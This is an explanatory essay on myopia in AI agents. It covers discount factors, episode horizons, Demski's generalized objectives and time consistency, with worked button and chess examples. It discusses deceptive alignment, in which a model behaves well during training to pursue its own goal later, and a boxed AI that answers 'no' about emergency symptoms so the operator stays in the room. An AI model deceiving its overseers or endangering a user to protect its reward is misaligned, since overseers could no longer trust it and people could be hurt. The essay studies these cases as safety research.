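# Types of myopia in AI agents: which can be written as an objective and which only as behaviour

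## What myopia means for an agent that plans

A myopic agent disregards some of the consequences of its actions, usually the later ones. An "agent" here is any system that chooses what to do next, such as a chess program, a robot that collects cans, or a language model that answers questions. *Myopia*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, describes the extreme case as an agent that considers only immediate rewards. It also describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query or task. These definitions are not quite the same, since one task can take many steps and bring many rewards. The word has never had a single settled meaning, so this section starts with the setting in which at least one of its meanings is exact.

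### Rewards, discounting and episodes

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a single number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let the policy depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, let it depend only on the current state, provided the state holds everything from the past that matters for the future.

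Rewards arrive in a stream, so the agent needs a way of adding them up. The textbook sum, starting from time t, is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 2 when γ = 0.5. When γ = 0 it is worth 1, because only the very next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call this last agent "myopic". (They call γ the discount *rate*, and some writers on AI safety likewise write "a discount rate of zero" when they mean γ = 0. To an economist a discount rate of zero means the opposite, no discounting at all.)

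Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot shows the effect of setting γ to 0. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans and risk running flat, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go home to recharge. Going home earns no reward on that step, so a robot with γ = 0 will never recharge if waiting brings in any cans at all. A robot with a higher γ will go home when the searching it can do afterwards is worth more than the reward it gives up on that step.

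A myopic agent can still plan, if planning means comparing courses of action by their predicted results. Even with γ = 0, the agent has to predict which action brings the best next reward, which can take a great deal of intelligence. An agent that counts rewards over a longer but limited period may plan many steps ahead within that period.

When an agent counts reward over only a limited stretch of time, that stretch is usually an episode. Some tasks fall naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. After each one the environment resets, and the next begins independently of how the last one ended. The agent can then add up its rewards until the episode ends, without discounting.

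### How the word entered AI safety

Cohen and colleagues designed a theoretical agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, a name already used in forum discussion of Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). BoMAI sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its output and enters its rewards. It plans over the whole episode, but only for that episode's reward. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world through the operator only when it is too late to raise any reward it counts, so gaining power there would not help it. The algorithm would need an impossible amount of computation, and Cohen and colleagues offer it as a design to approximate.

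Most later writers adopted the usage of "myopia" that Evan Hubinger introduced on 22 August 2019 in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019). Hubinger was looking for a property that would make a trained model safe and that an overseer could verify by inspecting the model's inner workings, because verifying a purely behavioural property would require testing every possible input. Myopia was one candidate. He described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it gets and ignores long-term consequences. He suggested implementing this as a "stop-gradient", an analogy he credited to Scott Garrabrant. In neural network training, the gradient indicates how to adjust each parameter to reduce error, and a stop-gradient blocks one path along which that signal would otherwise flow. Similarly, an agent with a stop-gradient optimises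 through one channel of influence and ignores another.

Five weeks later, in *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) grouped "Evan's notion of myopia" with two other names for what he thought was the same phenomenon. One was Garrabrant's "stop-gradients". The other was his own "directionality", the idea that when beliefs and reality disagree, a good reasoner changes the beliefs, not reality. He called the phenomenon "partial agency", meaning that an agent uses only some channels of influence, whereas "full agency" would use them all. He had previously tended to assume that all agents drift towards full agency and that attempts to engineer anything less would fail. But partial agency seemed to be everywhere in nature, and for beliefs it seemed to be exactly what one would want.

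His *Defining Myopia* followed on 19 October 2019. It is the most sustained attempt to make the notion precise, partly through "generalized objectives", which can give the rewards different weights for each decision.

### Why anyone wanted a short-sighted system

Hubinger was concerned about what he calls deceptive alignment, in which a model might acquire a goal during training that its designers did not intend, understand that it is being trained, and behave well so that it can pursue its own goal later. This only makes sense for a model that has something to gain by cooperating now and defecting later, which a myopic agent does not. Hubinger did not claim that myopia was enough for safety. Doing the task well would still have to be safe, and the training would still have to rule out ordinary failures to learn it.

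The other motive for myopia concerns prediction. Suppose designers train a model to imitate a human who is allowed to consult the model. If the model optimizes for its accuracy on later questions, it may do better by answering with a blank string. The model then only has to predict an unaided human, which is easier than predicting a human who is using the model's own answers. A myopic model gives its best imitation each time, so Hubinger argued that myopia makes the system *more* capable in this case. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes a variant in which a non-myopic imitator gives a human a needlessly simple plan, because a human carrying out a simple plan will be easier to imitate.

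The idea drew immediate objections. Alex Turner, commenting under Hubinger's post as TurnTrout, thought myopia had "the wrong shape". He thought deception comes from the incentive to accumulate power, so he suggested penalising a model for becoming more able to achieve its objective, which he expected to reduce capability less than myopia would. Hubinger conceded that myopia would be a serious handicap for a system meant to learn human values, but still favoured it for imitation. Demski questioned how short the time horizon would have to be, since a system with a one-second horizon would consume the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped in the next half.

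An agent can still cause harm within a well-placed window. In a comment on Cohen's post, Wei Dai imagined an operator who lists some symptoms and asks BoMAI whether they call for emergency treatment. If they do and BoMAI says so, the operator leaves for the hospital and the rewards stop, so BoMAI answers no. Cohen accepted that this limits what an operator can ask, because the operator can reward an answer that sounds plausible but cannot check whether it is true without leaving the room. BoMAI has no goals outside the room, as designed, but its answer could still keep someone from getting treatment.

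### What myopia is easily confused with

If the environment resets completely between episodes, nothing the agent does in one episode can affect the next. An agent that cares about all future episodes will then behave the same as one that cares only about the present episode. Whether an agent is myopic therefore depends on what it would do if its actions could affect later episodes. BoMAI's actions can, because the outside world carries on between episodes, but BoMAI is still myopic because it maximises a sum of rewards that stops at the episode's last step.

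A commenter on *Partial Agency* proposed that partial agency arises because learning algorithms treat their data points as independent samples, and so cannot detect one data point's influence on the next. Demski initially agreed, but later decided that independence was not the explanation. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses by their track record and does not assume independence. A hypothesis might predict badly today to make tomorrow's data easier to predict, but it loses weight for the bad prediction. A rival that predicts well today and also exploits the easier data tomorrow avoids that loss. The rival therefore gains weight until the first hypothesis can no longer influence the output, which leaves the predictor myopic even without episodes.

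An agent's ability to look ahead is independent of its ability to remember. BoMAI learns from its entire history but counts only the current episode's reward. The standard textbook policy is close to the reverse, because it reacts only to the present state and the designer chooses it for its long-run return. An agent with no memory can therefore be farsighted if the present state contains enough information.

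Myopic training rewards a system only for near results, whereas myopic cognition means that the trained system reasons only about near results. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "myopia" strictly in the second sense, and acknowledges that myopic training may not produce myopic cognition and that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic cognition is. The two can differ because the reward given in training need not be what the trained system internally tries to maximise. As Demski pointed out, a system could give myopic answers throughout training while holding less myopic values. It could also hold perfectly myopic values that have little to do with what its designers wanted.

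One part of a training process can be myopic while another is not. In *Non-myopia stories*, Berglund (2023) imagines a hundred stamp-collecting models. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to improve its score, updates each model every ten days. Every fifty days, an outer loop replaces the fifty worst models with copies of the fifty best. The updates can reinforce only behaviour that improves the score within ten days, while the copying favours behaviour that improves it over the whole fifty.

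An agent with γ = 0 that throws away a large future reward has made no error by the standard of its own objective. A chess program that looks only three moves ahead because it lacks time can make errors, since it is trying to win and its short view may make it lose. Economists have used "myopia" for both cases. *Myopic Separability*, a paper on consumer choice, notes that for Strotz, writing in 1956, a myopic plan was a naive one, in which the consumer plans on her present preferences and ignores the fact that she may have different ones next period. For Brown and Lewis in 1981, myopia was a taste for present over future consumption, which a consumer may have without overlooking anything.

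It can be very hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent gives later rewards less weight or just can't foresee them clearly. Suppose an agent values all future rewards equally but can foresee them only through noisy simulations. Its prior guess about any reward is normally distributed around zero with variance v, and the simulation noise is normal with variance nt, where t is the delay. The best estimate then multiplies the simulated reward by v/(v + nt), which equals 1/(1 + αt) with α = n/v. On average, the agent therefore chooses as if it cared less about rewards the later they come. Sharper foresight would change its choices, but not those of an agent that puts no weight on later rewards. This difference could in principle be used as a test, but a record of an agent's past choices may not show what it would do with sharper foresight.

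### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example simple enough to test every definition on. An agent has one button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 now and −10 at the next step, a net loss of 9. Not pressing it gives 0.

In the original, the loss from pressing falls in the next *episode*. One commenter found this very weird, since episodes are not supposed to affect one another. The reply was that the leak between episodes is deliberate, because it reveals non-myopia that would otherwise stay hidden. The designers hope the agent will press, because an agent that holds back is giving up reward now for more later, which is the same kind of trade a deceptive model makes in training.

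The goal of an agent that presses is easy to write down as "maximise the next reward". Other descriptions of myopia specify less of a goal. Hubinger's combines something to do (answer this question as well as possible) with something to leave out (the long-term consequences), while "does not manipulate its data" only rules something out. When *Defining Myopia* left a reader more confused, Demski replied about five months later that he had been using the word "myopia" as a "focusing object", and that he was inclined to think any definition too hasty, including his own.

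For each proposed kind of myopia, it matters in practice whether one can state it as a goal that the agent pursues or only as a pattern in what the agent does and fails to do. The reason is the one Hubinger gave at the start. An overseer might hope to find a goal by inspecting a model, but can establish a pattern of behaviour only by trying one input after another.

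## Definitions by discounting and by horizon

An agent that always maximises the next reward is aiming for reward 1 at step 1 and reward 2 at step 2. An ordinary objective cannot describe this agent because it gives each reward the same weight at every step. Demski's generalized objective can, because it gives each decision its own list of weights.

### A list of weights for every decision

A generalized objective assigns to each decision n a function fₙ, where the number fₙ(i) is how much decision n values the i-th reward. The agent then makes decision n by choosing the action with the highest expected value of

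fₙ(1)r₁ + fₙ(2)r₂ + fₙ(3)r₃ + …

where rᵢ is the i-th reward. Demski thought the weights should probably have a finite sum. Without one, several actions could each have an infinite total, and the agent could not rank them. The reward that comes straight after decision n is reward n (Sutton and Barto number it n + 1).

Here are the weights that three agents give to the first five rewards, at each of their first four decisions:

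| Decision | Absolute myopia | Two-step window | Fixed end after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 |

In the extreme case, which Demski calls absolute myopia, the agent makes each decision only for its immediate reward. The two-step window also includes the next reward and moves forward with every step. With a fixed end date, the agent counts fewer rewards as the date approaches.

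Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined nearly the same thing in *Time Consistent Discounting*, eight years before Demski, and called it a discount matrix. The entry for time t in column k is the weight that the agent at time k gives to the reward at time t, which is fₖ(t) in Demski's notation. They wanted to let the weights change with the agent's age, since people seem to become less short-sighted as they grow older.

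The two devices differ slightly. Lattimore and Hutter keep every weight between 0 and 1, whereas Demski allows any real number, so a reward could count negatively in a decision. Lattimore and Hutter also don't require the weights to have a finite sum. When the sum is infinite, they consider only environments whose rewards shrink fast enough for the agent to have a best policy.

Multiplying all the weights for one decision by the same positive number doesn't change what the agent chooses. The weights on rewards already received don't matter either, because no action can change those rewards. The zeros to the left of the diagonal in the table are therefore only a convention.

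Lattimore and Hutter call a matrix "sliding" when the weight depends only on the delay, i − n. The patterns for absolute myopia and the two-step window are sliding, since each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. The pattern for the fixed end date is not sliding, because a reward two steps away counts at decision 1 but not at decision 3.

### Weights that shrink with delay

Exponential discounting, the textbook case, has fₙ(i) = γ^(i−n) for every reward from the n-th onwards. Setting γ = 0 gives absolute myopia, if 0⁰ counts as 1.

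Economists usually write the same weights with a discount rate ρ instead of the factor γ. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews the standard model, in which each period of delay multiplies the weight by 1/(1 + ρ), so γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A factor of 0.1 is therefore a rate of 900 per cent per step. No finite rate gives absolute myopia, which is the limit as ρ goes to infinity.

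Hyperbolic discounting has fₙ(i) = 1/(1 + k(i − n)), where a larger k means a more short-sighted agent. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Exponential weights with γ = 0.5 start out similarly, at 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, but ten steps out the exponential weight is about 0.001 and the hyperbolic one is still about 0.09. The hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so strictly speaking they fail Demski's condition. Lattimore and Hutter fix this by raising the whole expression to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes the weights very little.

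Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler imitation of hyperbolic discounting. At step n, the immediate reward has weight 1 and a reward at any later step i has weight βδ^(i−n), with β and δ both usually below 1. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645. The weight falls by 55% between the current step and the next, then by 10% at each step after that. Frederick and colleagues trace the formula to Phelps and Pollak, who used it in 1968 to study how much one generation cares about the next. Elster applied it to individuals in 1979, and Laibson's work in the 1990s started a surge of interest among economists.

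All these weights are sliding. Strotz showed in the 1950s that exponential weights are the only sliding weights that never lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study weights that are not sliding. Their agent discounts exponentially at every step n, but with a factor g(n) that depends on the step, so that fₙ(i) = g(n)^(i−n). A hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, applies the same non-exponential weights at every step.

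### Weights that stop at a horizon

A horizon sets the weights of later rewards to 0 instead of shrinking them gradually. With a fixed end date m, every reward from the current step n to step m has weight 1, and the rest have weight 0. Lattimore and Hutter call this a fixed lifetime and point out that the designer has to know the lifetime beforehand. After step m, all remaining rewards have weight 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action to any other.

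With a moving window of H steps, fₙ(i) = 1 when 0 ≤ i − n < H. Lattimore and Hutter call this a constant horizon. Setting H = 1 gives absolute myopia again.

An agent that counts only the current episode, as BoMAI does, gives weight 1 to each reward until the episode ends and 0 to every later reward. Within the episode, it behaves like an agent with a fixed end date. When the next episode begins, the end date moves to the end of that episode, and the weight on that episode's rewards changes from 0 to 1.

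Economists have defined short horizons in terms of preferences, without using weights. In *Future-blindness and the product topology*, Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) consider an agent choosing between infinite streams of consumption. They call the agent N-blind if, whenever it strictly prefers stream x to stream y, it still prefers x however much y is improved after date N. Equivalently, the agent is indifferent between any two streams that agree up to date N. They also define a looser notion, eventual blindness, in which nothing matters to the agent after some finite date determined by its own preferences. An agent that adds up weighted rewards is eventually blind exactly when only finitely many of the weights differ from zero.

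Andrade and colleagues use a definition of myopia from Brown and Lewis's *Myopic Economic Agents* (1981) that is much weaker, because it lets the cut-off date depend on the streams and on the improvement. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have 1 now or 100 later. It takes the 1 if the 100 is at least 44 steps away, and any other fixed prize is also not worth waiting for if the delay is long enough. So this agent is myopic by Brown and Lewis's definition, as is one with γ = 0.999, which few people in AI safety would call myopic. Both agents still value the future, and would always wait for a prize that doubles with each step of delay.

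Andrade and colleagues' agent decides only once, at date 0, so their definitions describe a single list of weights. These definitions cannot distinguish an agent with a fixed end date from one with a moving window, because the two may have the same weights at date 0 and differ only at the next decision. Andrade and colleagues also mention a related model by Lovo and Polemarchakis in which agents live for ever but act in each period as if they had only N periods left. That is a moving window, and describing it takes a separate list of weights for each decision.

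The difference can greatly affect how much reward an agent gets. In an example of Lattimore and Hutter's, an agent can at each step either wait or collect a prize, which it can do only once. The prize is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on towards 1. Consider an agent with a two-step window that expects to carry out its plans. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next, so it waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because the next prize is always larger, it waits for ever and gets nothing.

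An agent with a fixed end date of step 10 also waits, but only until step 10, when it collects 10/11. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at step 3, because it values the 4/5 available one step later at only 0.72. The absolutely myopic agent collects 1/2 immediately, which is less than either of these agents gets but more than the agent with the two-step window ever gets. So lengthening an agent's window from one step to two can reduce its total reward.

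### The button

Pressing the button brings +1 now and −10 at the next step. By the definition of fₙ, the agent presses at step n when fₙ(n) is more than ten times fₙ(n + 1). The other values in the list don't affect this choice. If the loss instead comes five steps after the press, the agent presses when fₙ(n) is more than ten times fₙ(n + 5).

| Kind of weights | fₙ(i), for i from n onwards | Presses if the loss comes at the next step | Presses if the loss comes five steps later |
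|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | always | always |
| Exponential | γ^(i−n) | if γ < 0.1 | if γ < 0.63 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + k(i − n)) | if k > 9 | if k > 1.8 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if i = n, otherwise βδ^(i−n) | if βδ < 0.1 | if βδ⁵ < 0.1 |
| Exponential, changing with age | g(n)^(i−n) | at steps where g(n) < 0.1 | at steps where g(n) < 0.63 |
| Current episode only | 1 until the episode ends, then 0 | at the last step of each episode | at the last five steps of each episode |
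| Fixed end date m | 1 if i ≤ m, otherwise 0 | only at step m | only at steps m − 4 to m |
| Two-step window | 1 if i − n < 2, otherwise 0 | never | always |
| No discounting | 1 | never | never |

If the button is available at every step, an agent that always presses it gets +1 at the first step and −9 at every later step.

In the original button test, in *Open Problems with Myopia*, the agent that counts only the current episode always presses the button, because the loss comes in the next episode. In the table, the same agent usually refrains, because the next step is usually in the same episode. So whether this agent passes the test depends on where the designer puts the boundary between episodes.

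Most of the agents in the table, including several described as myopic in the literature, refrain from pressing under at least some settings. An agent with γ = 0.5 is very impatient by most standards, but it won't accept a loss of 10 at the next step for a gain of 1 now. Pressing the button is a strict test of myopia, and only an absolutely myopic agent presses it for every loss and every delay.

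A small weight on future outcomes is different from a weight of zero. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.05 presses when the loss is 10, but not when it is more than 20. For any γ above zero, a loss that comes after d steps makes the agent hold back if it exceeds 1/γᵈ. Hubinger's deceptive model behaves well now for the sake of a payoff later. A low discount factor raises the payoff needed to make this worthwhile but doesn't rule it out, whereas no later payoff would make it worthwhile for an absolutely myopic agent.

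This matters less if rewards are bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as Lattimore and Hutter assume, then with γ = 0.05 all future rewards together are worth at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The agent will behave exactly like an absolutely myopic one unless two of its actions differ by less than 0.053 in immediate reward. A designer who controls the scale of the rewards could therefore get most of the effect of absolute myopia from a low discount factor. Near-ties would remain a problem, and a deceptive model might well face one if good behaviour barely reduces its immediate reward.

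A moving window has the opposite weakness. The agent counts future losses inside the window in full and ignores any beyond it. The agent with a two-step window refuses to press if the loss comes at the next step, but if the loss comes one step later, it will press however large the loss is.

Every row of the table states what the agent pursues at each decision, rather than what it fails to do. But these goals need not combine into one goal for the agent. With exponential weights or a fixed end date, a single list of weights applies to every decision, apart from scale. The agent with a two-step window has one goal at step 1 and a different goal at step 2, and no single list of weights describes both.

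### A short goal or a short search

Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs often use a constant horizon, since they search only a fixed number of moves ahead. This fairly describes how the programs choose moves, but it is misleading as a description of their goal. A chess program is built to win, and the win may be eighty moves away.

Suppose a program looks four half-moves ahead (two moves by each side) and scores positions by counting material, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3. Its bishop is trapped, and the opponent will capture it on the fourth half-move. The program finds that it can push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen, which will force the opponent to use a move to capture the pawn. This delays the loss of the bishop until the sixth half-move, which is beyond the search. The program compares a loss of 3 with an apparent loss of 1, and gives up the pawn.

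At the program's next turn, the bishop is again four half-moves from capture. If the program can throw away another pawn the same way, it does. Eventually it runs out of such moves and loses the bishop anyway, so it has lost 5 points of material instead of 3. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect, in which a search of limited depth delays a loss instead of avoiding it.

An agent whose *goal* covered only the next four half-moves would make the same moves as the chess program, and they would be correct by its own standard. At each turn it prefers losing a pawn within those four half-moves to losing a bishop within them, and it is indifferent to what happens later. A faster computer would fix the chess program's mistake, because the program could then search far enough to find that it would lose the bishop either way, and it would keep its pawns. The agent with the short goal would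 still give up the pawns, even if it foresaw the loss of the bishop.

Andrade and colleagues deliberately define blindness to the future to include both agents that don't care about later generations and agents that find it takes too much effort to think about them. This is convenient for an economist who wants to predict choices, but an overseer who wants to predict what a system will do with more computing power most needs to know which kind of agent it is, and the definition doesn't distinguish them.

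The other weights can also have more than one source. Lattimore and Hutter mention that exponential weights suit an agent that expects to die with probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.05, such an agent presses the button because it thinks it will probably die before the loss, and it would stop pressing if it learned that it would survive. Hyperbolic weights can come from poor foresight. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) derive the factor 1/(1 + αt) for the agent with noisy simulations. This is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k. If α is above 9, that agent will press the button even when its simulation correctly shows a loss of 10, because it trusts the simulation so little that it treats the loss as less than 1.

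Frederick and colleagues found the same difficulty in experiments on people. In the studies they collected, estimated annual discount rates ranged from below zero to infinity. But a subject who turns down a larger, later payment may doubt that it will arrive, or expect inflation to reduce its value. Frederick and colleagues therefore use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later benefit, and reserve "time preference" for a preference for having the benefit sooner, which is the only one of these reasons that belongs in a restricted goal.

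An agent that searches only a short way ahead can still choose well. If its true weights are exponential with γ = 0.9, they add up to 10, and those more than fifty steps away contribute only about 0.05. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that cutting off consistent weights at a great enough depth does little harm to the agent's choices. They also think that game-playing programs rarely fail by waiting for ever, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

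### Goals that no list of weights can express

The formalism cannot express some goals, such as maximising average reward over an endless future, which is about as far from myopia as a goal can be. Changing any single reward makes no difference to the long-run average, so each reward would need a weight of zero. But if all the weights were zero, every future would have the same value, including one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives no reward. Demski noted this gap, and that exponential discounting only approaches this goal as γ approaches 1.

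In the button example, a single press leaves the average of an agent with this goal unchanged, so the agent has no reason to refrain at any particular step. But if it presses every time, its average falls to −9. The goal therefore gives the agent a reason to adopt a *policy* of refraining, and weights on single decisions cannot express that reason.

Weighted sums also can't represent a preference about the pattern of rewards. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Loewenstein and Prelec in which people planned five Saturday nights. When the only treat was a fancy French dinner, 89 per cent preferred to have it on the third weekend rather than the first. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 51 per cent still chose the third. Whatever the weights, the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both options, so in a weighted sum it shouldn't change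 anyone's choice. At least 38 per cent of the respondents must have changed theirs, apparently because they wanted to spread their treats out. These people don't think they made a mistake, and Frederick and colleagues see no reason to call it one.

These definitions put weights on rewards but not on the means of getting them, which is the omission that matters most for AI safety. For example, a predictor rewarded for accuracy might have several possible predictions that would each come true because people heard it. The predictor can choose whichever of these is easiest to get right. Since that choice raises its immediate reward, it has a reason to make it even under absolute myopia.

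## Whether dynamic inconsistency defines myopia

An agent with a two-step window has a new goal at every step, so it may make a plan at step 1 and drop it at step 2 without having learned anything new. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Demski suggested that it could serve as a general definition of myopia. On this definition, a generalized objective is myopic if fₙ(i) cannot be written as a function of i alone, so that the weight the agent gives to a particular reward depends on when it is deciding.

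Defining myopia as dynamic inconsistency would replace several loosely related notions with one exact condition. It also fits an everyday example of short-sightedness, the person who resolves to start saving next month and then doesn't.

### One list of weights for every decision

Taken literally, the condition catches too much. Exponential weights have fₙ(i) = γ^(i−n), which depends on n, so even an agent with γ = 0.999 would count as myopic. But γ^(i−n) equals γ^(−n) times γ^i, and γ^(−n) is the same for every reward the agent weighs at step n. Since scale doesn't affect choices, this agent always acts as if it used the single list γ^i. The condition therefore has to allow for scale. An objective is consistent if there is one list w(i), and a positive number aₙ for each step, such that

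fₙ(i) = aₙ w(i) for every i from n onwards.

With γ = 0.5, for example, the agent weights the rewards at steps 3 and 4 by 1/4 and 1/8 when it is at step 1, and by 1 and 1/2 when it is at step 3. Both weights are four times larger at step 3, but the reward at step 3 still counts twice as much as the reward at step 4.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent keeps to its plans exactly when the weights it gives to future rewards at one step differ only in scale from those it gives to the same rewards at any other step. They call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the policies that are best by any earlier step's weights are also best by the present step's weights. One direction of the proof is immediate, since weights that differ only in scale rank all reward streams the same way.

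For the other half, suppose an environment offers a single choice between a reward at an early date and another at a later date, and the agent values the two equally under its step 1 weights. If those weights are 0.8 and 0.4, for example, a reward of 0.5 at the early date ties with a reward of 1 at the later one. A consistent agent must still value them equally at step k, so its step k weights for the two dates must also be in the ratio 2 to 1. The same argument applies to every other pair of dates, so all the ratios between weights at step k must match those at step 1.

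An agent can therefore start with any list of weights and be consistent, as long as it keeps using the same list.

### Distance and date

People often don't keep using the same list of weights. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained this by separating two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. He might value a glass of champagne next 26 September according to how far off that day is, or because it is his birthday. The day remains his birthday as it approaches, so a weight based on the calendar date never upsets a plan, whereas a weight based on distance keeps changing as the day gets closer.

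When weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only exponential weights keep an agent consistent, which Strotz called the "harmony case". Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that plan in 1957 only if the two years still have the same relative importance. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem gives the same result. If weights depend only on distance, the agent at step 2 gives reward i + 1 the weight that it gave reward i at step 1, so f₂(i + 1) = f₁(i). If the agent is also consistent, f₂(i + 1) = a·f₁(i + 1) for some positive a. Therefore f₁(i + 1) = f₁(i)/a, so each weight is the one before multiplied by the same factor, γ = 1/a.

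An agent with hyperbolic weights can make a plan and later abandon it. Suppose an agent gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay) and will have a choice between a reward of 10 at time 10 and a reward of 15 at time 11. At time 0, the 10 is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 15 is worth 15/12, or 1.25, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. At time 10, the 10 is worth its full value and the 15, still one step away, is worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. Its preference changes at time 9, when both rewards are worth 5.

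The agent discounts the extra step of waiting more heavily as it gets closer. At time 0, the extra step lengthens the delay from 10 steps to 11 and lowers the weight by about 8 per cent. At time 10, it halves the weight. An exponential discounter always values the reward of 15 at 1.5γ times the reward of 10, so its preference never changes: it prefers the 15 if γ is above 2/3 and the 10 if γ is below 2/3.

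*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) traces the difference between exponential and hyperbolic discounting to one identity. With exponential weights, the weight for a delay of s + t equals the weight for s times the weight for t. Hyperbolic weights such as 1/(1 + t) don't satisfy this identity. Multiplying the weights for two one-step delays gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the weight for a single two-step delay is 1/3.

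### Three properties that are easy to mix up

The hyperbolic agent's weights have the wrong shape at every moment, which suggests that one could detect inconsistency by examining an agent's preferences at a single time. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this is a mistake. He distinguishes three properties:

- A *stationary* agent cares only about the gap between two dates. If at time 0 it prefers 15 at time 11 to 10 at time 10, then at time 0 it also prefers 15 at time 1 to 10 immediately.
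- A *time-invariant* agent has the same attitude to delay whenever someone asks. If it would wait one step for the 15 at time 0, it would also wait one step for it at time 10.
- A *time-consistent* agent ranks two dated rewards the same way whenever it considers them. If at time 0 it prefers 15 at time 11 to 10 at time 10, it still does at time 10.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose an agent is stationary and time-invariant, and plans at time 0 to wait for the 15 at time 11. Because it is stationary, at time 0 it would also wait one step for 15. Because it is time-invariant, at time 10 it will also wait one step, and so it carries out its plan.

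Here is how six agents choose between 10 and a 15 that comes one step later:

| Agent | Choice at time 0, for times 0 and 1 | Plan at time 0, for times 10 and 11 | Choice at time 10, for times 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Exponential, γ falling from 0.9 to 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Exponential, γ rising from 0.5 to 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
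| Fixed end date at time 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The hyperbolic agent is invariant but not stationary. The two agents with a changing γ, like those Gan and colleagues study, are stationary but not invariant. At any one moment each looks like a standard exponential discounter, and its inconsistency appears only when it chooses again later. The agent with a fixed end date is neither stationary nor invariant, because delay matters more to it as the end approaches, yet it never changes its plans. Consistency therefore doesn't require invariance, and Millner (2018) uses this point to argue that a group whose members discount the future differently can still choose consistently.

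Halevy also put these three comparisons to first-year economics students. Each student chose between $100 immediately and various sums a week later, and then between $100 in four weeks and the same sums in five weeks. Four weeks later the students made the second choice again, when the $100 had become immediate. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were consistent, but 15 of those 56 did not have stationary preferences. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had stationary preferences, so a single session would not have revealed their inconsistency.

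An apparent reversal can also come from a change of circumstances. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes wine occasionally but not on consecutive days. She wants wine today, having had none yesterday, but doesn't want it in ten days' time, because she knows she will have some the day before. When the tenth day comes, she still won't want it, so she is consistent. She is not stationary, though, and someone who recorded only "wine or no wine" would think her attitude had changed.

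The post concludes that Halevy's result assumes separability, meaning that the value of a reward doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. Halevy says he doesn't assume this. The objection seems right for preferences like the wine drinker's, but it doesn't affect agents that add up weighted rewards, since a weighted sum is separable by construction.

### Short-sighted agents that keep to their plans

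Dynamic inconsistency does not define myopia, because an agent can be short-sighted and still consistent. The table contains two such agents. One of them, with γ = 0.05, will give up 15 at the next step for anything above 0.75 now, and it would have planned the same exchange years in advance. The hyperbolic agent needs at least 7.5 now to make that exchange. Demski's condition classes the hyperbolic agent as myopic but not the agent with γ = 0.05, even though the latter values next-step reward only a tenth as much as the hyperbolic agent does.

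The gap between the two agents widens with longer delays. Suppose an agent can give up a reward of 1 now for a payoff 100 steps later, with no further choice to make. The hyperbolic agent accepts if the payoff is more than 101. A consistent agent with γ = 0.5 needs more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The inconsistent agent is therefore far more dangerous if the worry, like Hubinger's, is that a model will behave well now for the sake of a later payoff.

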